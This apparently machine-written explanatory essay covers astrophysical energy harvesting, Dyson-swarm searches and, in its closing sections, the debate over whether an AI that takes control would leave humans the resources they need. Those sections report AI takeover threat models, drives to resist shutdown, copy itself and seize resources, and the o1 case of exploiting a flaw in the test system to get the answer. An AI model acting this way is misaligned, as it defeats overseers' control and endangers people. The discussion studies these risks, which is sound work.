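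Magnetic fields could remove the need for such speeds. According to *Fifty years of energy extraction from rotating black hole* (2019), they can let a charged particle leave with more than twice the energy it arrived with. The extra energy still comes from the hole's rotation, so the 29 per cent limit on the total still applies. Astrophysicists think a related magnetic process drives the jets from black holes at the centres of some galaxies, but nobody knows how to build a machine that uses it.

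### Hawking radiation

Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off heat radiation and slowly evaporate. Smaller holes are hotter and brighter, so a small enough hole would turn any matter fed to it into radiation. *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity* describes this as converting matter to energy "forever and with perfect efficiency". In practice some of the energy would leave as neutrinos, which pass through almost everything.

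Only black holes within a narrow range of masses would be useful. By the rough estimates in *Comments on magnetic black holes* (2020), a 100 kg hole would evaporate in about 10^-12 seconds, while one of 10^13 kg would supply only about a megawatt. In *Are Black Hole Starships Possible*, Crane and Westmoreland (2009) choose a mass of roughly a million tonnes. Their formulas imply that such a hole would be several hundred times smaller than a proton, radiate about 6 × 10^16 W and last about 16 years if no matter were added. That is 3,000 times the power humanity uses, and releasing that much heat at the Earth's surface would exceed the estimated threshold for a runaway greenhouse effect.

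Crane and Westmoreland would make the hole by focusing a pulse of gamma rays on one point, using a laser with a billion tonnes of active material. Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues (2024), in *No black holes from light*, calculate that this would fail for any hole with a radius between 10^-29 and 10^8 metres. Light that intense turns into electrons and positrons, which carry the energy away at nearly the speed of light. To overcome this loss at the size Crane and Westmoreland propose, the laser would need a power of more than 10^66 W, about 10^25 times the output of the brightest quasars.

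Page (2025) replies in *Light Black Holes from Light* that light could form black holes in idealised cases, such as the collision of two nearly flat pulses. But Page agrees that people are highly unlikely to make one this way, so the objection to the laser holds in practice.

Feeding the hole would be another problem. To keep its mass constant, a million-tonne hole would need about 0.6 kg of matter per second. Its radiation would be about nine million times the Eddington limit, the level at which radiation pushes gas outward as strongly as gravity pulls it in. Gamma rays push on gas less than ordinary light does, but the difference is probably too small to let gas fall in, so the fuel would have to arrive as a dense, fast beam aimed at a target smaller than a proton. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), which uses such holes in a model of how civilisations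 spread, calls its estimates of how fast they could consume matter "effectively pure guesses".

### Stellivores

Clément Vidal thinks some civilisations may already live on the matter of stars, and that astronomers may have catalogued them as ordinary double stars. In these systems, a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole draws gas from a companion. The dense object would be the civilisation, and it would live on the gas it draws.

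Vidal and Kadian count a system as a candidate only if it feeds intermittently and expels some of the gas. Their examples include the white dwarf system SS Cygni, the neutron star Aquila X-1 and the black hole V404 Cygni.

| Observation | Stellivore interpretation | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SS Cygni repeatedly brightens and fades | it controls when it feeds | gas collects in the disc until it heats up and pours inwards |
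| Some neutron stars give off bursts of X-rays | they store fuel and burn it when needed | hydrogen and helium build up on the surface until they ignite |
| Exploding white dwarfs throw out heavy elements | the elements are waste | the explosion mixes in material from the white dwarf |
| Aquila X-1 shows almost none of the regular pulses expected from a strong magnetic field | it adjusts its field to control feeding | its field may be too weak to channel the gas |
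| "Spider pulsars" blow gas off their companions | they use the gas as thrust to steer towards new stars | the pulsar's radiation heats the companion and strips it |

Vidal and Kadian's main evidence is power density, the power a system handles per kilogram. It averages 0.32 W/kg for the neutron stars in their sample and 0.41 W/kg for the black holes, compared with about 2 W/kg for a human body and 100 W/kg for a candle. But the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies average 0.48 W/kg, and white dwarfs that steadily pull in matter, which they exclude as candidates, also have high power densities.

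Vidal and Kadian conclude that high power density is necessary for life but is not proof of it. Their own figures cast doubt on whether it is necessary, since the Earth as a whole has a power density of 3 × 10^-8 W per kilogram, far below that of the lifeless Sun.

Vidal's book *The Beginning and the End* (2013) makes predictions that could test the idea. One is that younger galaxies should contain fewer feeding systems, but ordinary astrophysics predicts this too, because white dwarfs and neutron stars take time to form. A better test is whether fast-moving systems head for the nearest star more often than expected by chance. Centauri Dreams' *Star Harvest* (2024) describes how a spider pulsar might work as a steerable engine.

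*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that standard models already explain many observations of these systems. Haqq-Misra told Universe Today (*New Study Examines How Extraterrestrial Civilizations Could Become "Stellivores"*) that he and his colleagues cannot claim that most or all of them are civilisations, but do not want to rule out that some are.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues also overstate how much energy these systems use. Their average for neutron stars, 2.8 × 10^40 J a year, is a thousand times what Vidal and Kadian's data imply. The corrected figure is still 2,300 times the Sun's output. These systems show how much power accretion can release, but they give little reason to think that anyone controls it.

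### What removing the Sun's mass would do to the Earth

A swarm of solar collectors could let the Earth's share of sunlight through and lose little energy by doing so. The Sun's matter is harder to share, because a dismantled Sun could not keep warming the Earth, and removing even a small part of its mass would affect the Earth.

A star like the Sun shines roughly in proportion to the fourth power of its mass. If the removed gas left the solar system, the Sun's weaker gravity would also let the Earth drift outwards, in inverse proportion to the remaining mass. The Earth's sunlight would then vary as

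M^4 × M^2 = M^6.

If the Sun lost 1 per cent of its mass, the sunlight reaching Earth would fall by 6 per cent once the Sun had adjusted, which could take tens of millions of years. In the climate models described earlier, a drop close to that size eventually freezes the oceans.

Fast harvesting would probably overheat the Earth first. If reactors near the Sun released 10^30 W, the Earth would receive about 2,500 times its present sunlight, and its surface would reach roughly 2,000 K.

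Removing the Sun's mass slowly could instead keep the Earth habitable for longer. The Sun is brightening and will make the Earth too hot within one to two billion years. Taking mass away lowers the pressure in the Sun's core and slows fusion. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that removing about 2 × 10^19 kg a year, a fiftieth of the mass of the largest asteroid, would keep the Earth's sunlight constant. Lifting this mass would take at least 0.03 per cent of the Sun's output. They find that the removal would lengthen the Sun's main-sequence life by six billion years if the gas left the solar system, or by ten billion if it stayed inside the Earth's orbit.

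Harry simulated a removal rate two and a half times as high and found that the main sequence lasted only 0.4 billion years longer. Scoggins and Kipping combined models of ordinary stars of different masses, which treats the Sun as if it had always had its reduced mass. Harry simulated the Sun itself, including the helium already in its core, so Harry's result for the main sequence is more believable. Even so, the Earth in Harry's model stays in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

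But Harry's constant rate would remove too much mass. By the end of the main sequence, the Sun would shine at 88 per cent of its present brightness and the Earth would be 15 per cent farther away, so the Earth would receive two-thirds of its present sunlight. It would freeze without far more carbon dioxide in the air. The operators would have to adjust the rate as the Sun aged.

An AI that removed gas from the Sun at Scoggins and Kipping's rate could fuse the hydrogen to produce about 3 × 10^26 W, three-quarters of the Sun's present output, without dimming the Earth's sunlight. The reactors would have to release their heat far from the Earth. At Saturn's distance, reactors radiating equally in all directions would add less than 1 per cent to the energy the Earth receives.

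Making the Sun's fuel last as long as possible would conflict with keeping the Earth where it is. Scoggins and Kipping suggest reducing the Sun to a red dwarf with a tenth of its current mass and gradually returning the removed gas, which might keep it shining for some 50 trillion years. A star that small gives off about a thousandth of the Sun's light, so the Earth would have to move to about a thirtieth of its current distance to stay warm.

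People could survive the loss of the Sun only if something replaced its light. Harry proposes fusing gas from Jupiter and the other giant planets and sending the energy to the Earth as laser light, though people would then depend on whoever ran the lasers. Those planets hold enough fuel to match the Earth's present sunlight for about 9 × 10^15 years. This would take 1.7 × 10^17 W, less than a trillionth of the 10^30 W that the fastest star lifting could supply.

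## Harvesting galaxies and the searches for civilisations that do it

The Milky Way gives off about 10^37 W, roughly 26 billion times the Sun's output, so an AI that had used up the Sun could find far more energy around other stars, and more still in other galaxies. But because the universe is expanding, most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already too far away for anything leaving now to reach.

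### The reachable universe

Gravity holds the Milky Way together with about fifty neighbours, known as the Local Group. The space between this group and others is stretching. Cosmologists track the stretching with a scale factor a(t), which is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between groups have doubled. Light keeps the same speed while the gaps grow, so it covers a smaller share of each gap every year. In terms of today's distances, the farthest that light leaving now can ever get is

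reach = ∫ c/a(t) dt (from now to the infinite future).

If the expansion were slowing down, this integral would have no limit. In the standard model of cosmology, however, dark energy makes the expansion accelerate, and distances eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did, a(t) would be e^(t/17.3), with t in billions of years, and the reach would be 17.3 billion light years. The expansion is currently slightly faster, which lowers the reach to 16.5 billion light years.

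*The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives that radius for the region that anything leaving the Earth now could affect. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion light years. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Telescopes still show galaxies outside the region as they were long ago. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already out of reach.

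Ord estimates that the stars in this region together give off 4 × 10^46 W, which is 4.06 on the Kardashev index. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the travel speed, so a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. About 98 per cent of the matter in and between these galaxies is dark matter or extremely thin gas, and nobody knows how to use either.

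A civilisation could bring little of this energy home. A probe that travels more than half the maximum distance can never return or even send a message back. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation that tried to gather all the matter together, burning some of it as fuel, would end up with at most 35 per cent of it. If its colonies first had to travel outwards at the speed of light, they would keep only 7.7 per cent. An AI would therefore have reason to settle distant galaxies only if it cared about what happened there, and not just about its own power supply.

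All these limits assume that dark energy stays constant. Results from the DESI galaxy survey in 2024 and 2025 hint that it may be weakening. If the universe's expansion eventually stopped accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies would have no fixed limit.

### What a delay costs

For each year that a civilisation waits, the radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost is

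3 × 1/(16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10 a year,

or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. A month's delay costs a twelfth as much, about one part in 66 billion, or one in 60 billion with Ord's rounding.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0000000015% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
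| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | everything outside the Local Group |

Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, so a month's delay puts between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion of them permanently out of reach. But he thinks the proportion lost is what matters for most purposes. He argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. Even a third of that improvement would be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the spacecraft's speed.

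A civilisation that delays also loses the light that stars give off in the meantime. The Sun gives off about a ten-billionth of its lifetime's light each year. For a civilisation that could only collect starlight, and only from stars like the Sun, this would increase the loss from delay by roughly half. It would hardly matter to a civilisation that could use the mass of stars, because stars radiate so little of their mass.

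### Armstrong and Sandberg's probes

Armstrong and Sandberg designed their swarm of collectors around the Sun to power the launch of probes towards every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a replicator that could land on an asteroid and build whatever it needed. They assume the replicator would weigh 30 grams, using the acorn as their model, which weighs about a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a self-replicating probe that Freitas designed in 1980.

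Electromagnetic launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, which would then coast for billions of years. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into power and the launchers waste half of that power.

| How the probe stops | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Probes | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
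| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The probes in the last row rely on the expansion of space, which gradually slows anything coasting through it relative to the galaxies it passes. This works only for the most distant targets.

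The energy needed is small because the replicators do the rest of the work when they arrive. With 500-tonne replicators, the fusion version would use the swarm's entire output for 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journey.

### Slowing down and dust

Stopping is harder than starting, since a probe has to carry its own brakes. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, then stopping from speed v requires

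launch mass = final mass × exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)].

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the exhaust velocity, u, of a fusion rocket is 8.4 per cent of the speed of light. To stop from 80 per cent of light speed, the rocket needs a launch mass about 450,000 times its final mass, or nearly 14 tonnes for a final mass of 30 grams. A fission rocket stopping the same 30 grams from 99 per cent of light speed would weigh more than Jupiter.

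They assume that the rocket feeds its own engine into the exhaust as it slows, until only the replicator is left. A fission engine can't shrink that far, because a chain reaction needs far more than 30 grams of uranium. If the smallest working engine weighed 50 kg, every fission probe would have to be about 1,700 times heavier. Collecting the energy would then take five weeks instead of half an hour, which is still not much for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm.

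Dust is a more serious problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For a frontal area of one square centimetre, Armstrong and Sandberg get about 31 for the farthest galaxies, and allow 40 probes for each. But R rises exponentially with the area. At ten square centimetres, each of those galaxies would need around 10^15 probes.

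A 5 kg probe as dense as water, with a frontal area of one square centimetre, would be 50 metres long. With the same density and frontal area, the 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 km long. Armstrong and Sandberg mention possible defences, such as a light shield flying ahead to ionise the dust and a magnetic field to deflect it, but leave them out of the calculation. The heavier probes don't look workable without some kind of shield. Because dust is much thicker inside galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching from staging points roughly 10,000 light years outside the Milky Way.

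They wanted to sharpen the old question of why nobody has seen aliens. If intergalactic travel is this easy, other civilisations could have done it already. They count 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now.

### Waste heat from galaxies

Astronomers can check whether anyone has harvested the galaxies they can see. Collectors at around 300 K would give off waste heat mainly as infrared light with a wavelength near 10 micrometres, so a harvested galaxy would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

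Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, write the balance as

α + ε = γ + ν'.

Here α is the starlight that the collectors absorb, ε is energy from other sources, such as fusion, γ is waste heat, and ν' is energy that leaves in some other form, such as radio beams. All four are fractions of the galaxy's total starlight. If ε and ν' are small, the waste heat roughly equals the captured starlight.

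The Ĝ survey, or G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), published its first large search in 2015. It searched about 100,000 sources, mostly galaxies, in images from NASA's infrared telescope WISE for unusual infrared colours. It found no sign of a galaxy-wide civilisation, but could rule out only those using more than about 50 to 80 per cent of their galaxy's starlight. Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, especially in galaxies that are forming many stars or have a black hole pulling in matter at the centre, and astronomers can't distinguish this glow from a civilisation's waste heat by colour alone.

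Curtis and colleagues tried to separate collectors' waste heat from a galaxy's other light by fitting the galaxy's brightness at 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to infrared, with a model of its stars, dust, black hole and possible collectors. To test the method, they added artificial waste heat to the data for 129 nearby galaxies. They could detect collectors that captured 4 to 5 per cent of the light in old galaxies with little star formation, but in dusty spirals the collectors had to capture about 20 per cent to be detected.

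The light from every real galaxy could be explained without collectors. For typical old galaxies without a bright central black hole, less than 0.3 per cent of the starlight could be going into collectors warmer than about 100 K. When a search of n galaxies finds no collectors, the true share of galaxies with them is probably below 3/n, or 2.3 per cent for 129 galaxies. Allowing for swarms the method would miss, Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have civilisations using a quarter of their galaxy's starlight.

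*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers far more galaxies, about 20,000, and gives limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that the calculation assumes every galaxy is as bright as the Milky Way, so the limits are not measurements of individual galaxies. The calculation also leaves out the galaxies whose infrared glow looks most like waste heat.

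Colder collectors would escape both searches. In 2016, Lacki considered the extreme case of a civilisation that hides its whole galaxy behind a screen only slightly warmer than the background radiation of the universe, which would let it get the most work from its starlight. Such a galaxy would glow in microwaves. Lacki found none in the Planck space telescope's catalogue, which would have shown a screened galaxy like the Milky Way out to 2.3 billion light years. The search covered about three million galaxies. Lacki concluded that Type III civilisations effectively do not exist, but the search excludes only complete screens at very low temperatures. In 2019, Lacki pointed out that a civilisation might enclose only dim stars, which last longest and are the most numerous but supply little of a galaxy's light.

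Radio searches give a separate limit. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), at most one in a million moderately large galaxies contains radio transmitters of Type III power. But a civilisation could use a galaxy's energy without broadcasting any of it.

### Project Hephaistos

A swarm around a single star should also glow in the infrared. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years, using data from the WISE and Gaia satellites and the 2MASS infrared survey. After they excluded young stars, which often have dusty discs, and other sources with natural explanations, seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs. Their infrared glow matched that of swarms at 100 to 275 K capturing 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light.

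In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars were ordinary red dwarfs with no sign of youth, which made a dusty disc less likely. A dusty galaxy behind a star remained a possible natural explanation, because WISE's images are blurred over 6 to 12 arcseconds at the relevant wavelengths, so the galaxy can look like part of the star.

In a *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) checked this for two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope, whose images are much sharper. A swarm would give off its heat within about one Earth-Sun distance of its star, too close for Webb to separate the two. The infrared instead came from an object about one arcsecond to the side of each star, and spectra showed that both objects were galaxies billions of light years away.

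| Candidate | Evidence by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A | nearby radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| B, C | strong signs of a background object |
| D, E | background galaxies, confirmed by Webb |
| F | no sign of contamination yet |
| G | background galaxy with a feeding black hole |

The other entries come from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), which compared each star's position with the centre of its infrared glow and searched older images. These checks found no obvious problem with F, but that is weak evidence for a swarm, because they also found none with D or E, and Webb observations later revealed a galaxy behind each of those two.

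Suazo and colleagues had expected few such coincidences. They estimated that a random star has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a suitable galaxy, which gives two or three cases among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues explain that some stars were in that group only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright enough. The same chance gives about 60 cases among all five million stars. That is too high, since other tests would have removed many of them, but it shows how seven could appear by accident.

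### What the searches leave open

The searches make it unlikely that many nearby galaxies contain civilisations using a quarter or more of the starlight and releasing it as warm infrared. They are much weaker evidence against smaller users. One per cent of the Milky Way's output is 10^35 W, or 2.9 on the Kardashev index, and the method of Curtis and colleagues could not detect that level of use even in an old, quiet galaxy. They calculate that a complete Dyson swarm around the Sun would fall short of what an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, one of the nearest galaxies, could detect by about a factor of ten. Project Hephaistos could find swarms around individual stars, but it examined only about one in 50,000 of the Milky Way's stars.

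A civilisation that expands quickly is also hard to detect before it arrives. Ord points out that if it spreads at half the speed of light, it is already halfway here when the light from its first stars reaches Earth. At 99 per cent of light speed, it would have covered 99 per cent of the distance. A civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at that speed would be visible for only about ten million years before it arrived, so astronomers are unlikely to be looking during that time.

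Some people might take the empty sky as evidence that advanced AI does not go on to harvest stars. The inference is weak, because there may have been nobody to build such an AI. Suppose n civilisations have built one in the region searched, and each AI has a chance p of harvesting visibly. The probability of seeing nothing is

(1 − p)^n.

If n is 100 and p is 90 per cent, the chance of finding nothing is practically zero. If n is 0, it is 1 whatever p is. Suppose someone gives even odds to n being 0 or 100, and even odds to p being 90 per cent or 1 per cent. If a search then finds nothing, the probability they give to p being 90 per cent should fall only from 50 to 42 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar for anyone who thinks technological life may well be very rare.

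An AI built on Earth could also endanger people without being visible from another galaxy. Releasing about 10^16 W at the Earth's surface could kill most of humanity, and the Milky Way's output is 10^21 times greater than that.

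## Whether a powerful AI would leave humans the resources they need

An AI with enough power to overheat the Earth would not necessarily do so. That would depend on what it was trying to achieve and on how much it would lose by sparing people. The argument that it would take what humans need has four premises:

- The AI becomes too powerful for humans to stop.
- It has at least one goal that it could always serve better with more energy or matter.
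- It gains more from taking the resources humans depend on than the taking costs.
- It gives no weight to whether humans survive, and nobody else gives it a reason to spare them.

If all four are true, people die as a side effect. Most of the dispute is about the AI's goals.

### Resources as a means to other goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess robot, if sufficiently capable, would stop people from switching it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It could not win games while switched off, and more computing power would help it win more. The example comes from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". The resources he lists are space, time, matter and free energy (energy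 that can do useful work).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI would not necessarily be kind. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as gathering resources, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents would pursue them.

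Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead an AI to gather resources without limit. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them quickly, then keep using resources to check that it had counted correctly. An AI whose goals concerned only its home planet might still seek matter from other stars to build defences and computers, and self-replicating probes would let it collect that matter with little effort.

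The paperclip example works only if the AI has no reason at all to leave the resources alone. Suppose it starts with a one-in-a-million chance of having miscounted, and each check halves that chance. After 40 checks the chance is about 10^-18, so the AI would stop if it cared about stopping more than a billionth of a billionth as much as it cared about the paperclips.

Bostrom also gives exceptions. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily reach and use them, or for one whose rivals already hold everything within reach.

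### A mathematical model of indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into theorems. They divide the universe into regions and give the AI a utility function, a number that measures how well an outcome serves its goals. The total utility is the sum over all regions:

U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n),

where s_i is the state of region i. The AI is indifferent to a region if U_i is the same whatever happens there. Resources that it takes from one region let it do more in the others.

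Let u be the most utility the AI can get from the other regions without using anything from the region where humans live, and let u' be what it can get with that region's resources. Assume that taking them yields more than it costs, as with a solar panel that repays the energy spent on making it. If the AI is indifferent to the human region and u' is greater than u, every best plan takes resources from there. If the AI does care about the region, but its best and worst states differ by at most Δ in utility, every best plan still takes resources from there whenever

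u' − u > Δ.

Slight concern can therefore protect people only if it is worth at least as much to the AI as the resources are.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of zeros and ones. The AI wants ones, and values them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a digit. If it gives no weight to the region where humans live, it burns every digit there except perhaps one, provided there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere. If it gives that region some weight, it burns some of the digits and turns the rest into ones. In both cases, humans who wanted any other pattern there don't get it.

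The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and depend heavily on the assumptions that the AI knows everything relevant and always finds the best plan. The theorems also do not show that the AI would take enough to kill anyone, since putting a single solar panel in a desert would count as taking resources. The AI would take that much only if further resources remained useful to it until little was left for people.

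### Doubts about open-ended goals

Some critics think that intelligence would make an AI cooperative. Mark Waser, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite, argued that cooperation and trade help with most goals too, so intelligent systems would tend to become ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the AI in their model trades only while trade yields more than force. Comparative advantage does not change this, because it guarantees a gain from trade but does not guarantee that humans would get enough to live on.

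In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis, imagining an AI whose desires are random. Gallow finds that such an AI would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or keep more options open. But Gallow would give no better than even odds that it gathers resources.

This weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to resource gathering, though perhaps only a little. Energy and matter are among the main things that keep options open, and one critic objects that Gallow's models include no action like building up resources for later use. Companies also do not choose an AI's goals at random.

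Yudkowsky expects companies to produce AI with open-ended goals because they want it to solve hard problems. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that training an AI to solve such problems also trains it to persist. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a security exercise, but the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test system, started the program, and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky adds that if OpenAI built an AI that ran quietly on a small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

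In the o1 example, the model persisted at a task with a clear end, so it is only weak evidence that an AI would keep gathering energy after finishing its work. But Yudkowsky also points out that an AI with a hundred desires would want the Sun's whole output if even one of them had no upper limit. Similarly, in a group of AI systems, one with an unlimited goal could start a rapid expansion unless the others restrained it. If AI systems gained power gradually, however, they might spend years too weak to take what they wanted, and would have reason to compromise with people during that time.

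### What follows if an AI is indifferent

Yudkowsky uses the comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 to answer people who expect an AI to ignore the Earth because the solar system is so large. Arnault could easily spend the $77 but would need a reason to. Even if he spent at random, he could make only 2.2 billion purchases of that size, and there are far more things than that he could buy. The website of If Anyone Builds It makes the same point by noting that hardly anyone puts out sugar for the nearest anthill, though sugar is cheap.

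In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares adds that an indifferent AI could take both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as living matter held more energy than it took to harvest. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. This is roughly right, since the lower estimate given earlier for all living matter, 2 × 10^22 J, equals about eight days of sunlight on the world's land. A complete Dyson swarm would produce that much energy in about 50 microseconds.

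Soares also thinks an AI would have a reason apart from energy to kill people, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build another. He expects killing them to be easier than watching them all.

These arguments refute the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to protect people. They do not show that an AI would be indifferent to people, and Soares says in the comments that his case needs a separate argument for that. They also depend on tiny gains. An indifferent AI would take 50 microseconds' worth of energy if collecting it used less energy than that, but an AI that cared about people even slightly might leave it.

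### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pressed this objection in a comment on Soares's post. He estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide the matter. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, and he guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

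The expansion of the universe supports his range if the AI wants distant galaxies. A month's delay puts a fraction of 1.5 × 10^-11 of them out of reach. A delay of two days loses a trillionth, five and a half years a billionth, and a century about 2 × 10^-8. The Sun matters far less than these losses, because it is one star among at least 10^21.

An AI that wants only the Sun's energy would have to give up a much larger share of its resources to leave humans what they need. If it built a swarm at Mercury's distance and left a simple hole for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would give up 14,000 times the top of Christiano's range, though sending the Earth laser light instead might use only about three billionths of the Sun's output.

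Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth is more likely to wreck the Earth's climate than a Dyson swarm is to block the Sun. This fits the order in which the two would happen. After about nine doublings of today's energy use, the heat released on the ground would reach 10^16 W, which could kill most people. It would take about 40 doublings to capture 6 per cent of the Sun's light, which might be enough to freeze the Earth eventually.

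He considers war between AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A delay that would barely affect AI systems as a group could leave one of them far behind its rivals. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every year, and one pauses its growth for a month to protect people. Its share of their combined industry falls from 50 to 48.6 per cent. That loss is about a billion times larger than the share of galaxies that a month's delay puts out of reach. If their industries doubled every two weeks, its share would fall to 18 per cent. Unless both sides could agree to pause, an AI would have to care a great deal about people to accept such a loss.

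Soares replied that he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any fight over resources short. The disagreement is partly about engineering, because it depends on how far ahead the leading AI would be and how fast it could build.

The researcher Carl Shulman supported Christiano and answered the worry about rival superintelligences. He wrote that several AI guards for each person would need little energy compared with the people themselves. Even at a kilowatt per person, guarding 8 billion people would take 8 × 10^12 W, or 2 × 10^-14 of the Sun's output. Shulman also objected to telling people that they will almost certainly die if this is untrue, because most care more about whether they and their families survive than about who controls the galaxies. Soares denied that he had misled anyone. He said that every plausible future he saw for humanity after a takeover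 involved something he would call death.

### When slight concern is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Christiano that an AI's slight concern for humans could save most people. A reader of his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) objected that caring a little about something does not mean spending a little on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

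Two invented utility functions show how much this matters. Suppose an AI can reach R = 10^22 stars, and sparing humans costs a fraction f = 1.5 × 10^-11 of them, the loss from a month's delay. If its utility is the number of stars it gets plus a fixed bonus v for human survival, it spares people only if

v > fR = 1.5 × 10^11.

Human survival would have to be worth more to it than 150 billion stars. But suppose its utility is instead

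U = (1 − w) ln x + w ln y,

where x is what it keeps and y is what it spends on people. It then does best by spending the share w on people, however rich it becomes. With w = 10^-10, it would be willing to spend more than six times the cost of the month's delay.

Greenblatt means the second kind of concern, which people often show. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The reader replied that this may be peculiar to humans and a poor guide to AI systems trained by reinforcement, which rewards successful behaviour. Humans are the only example available, and they have also driven many species extinct.

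An AI that spent some resources on people might still not give them what they wanted. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or permanently enforce the values of the 2020s. It might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. Similarly, people who love nature might remove its parasites if they could. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that the outcome would also be horrible if an AI valued people as historical relics.

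Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations rather than predictions. The list shows that many kinds of concern would fail, but the number of ways to fail does not indicate how likely they are. Greenblatt thinks that respecting what existing beings want is a fairly natural form of concern, and that AI systems could well pick it up even if nobody tried hard to instil it.

### Payment from other civilisations

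An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or at least for the information needed to recreate them. Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens, but thinks most people who ask why an AI would kill them have something else in mind.

Other proposals involve parties that can never communicate. In acausal trade, each side helps the other because it predicts that the other is doing the same. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, is that an agent's choice to be generous is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will make the same choice.

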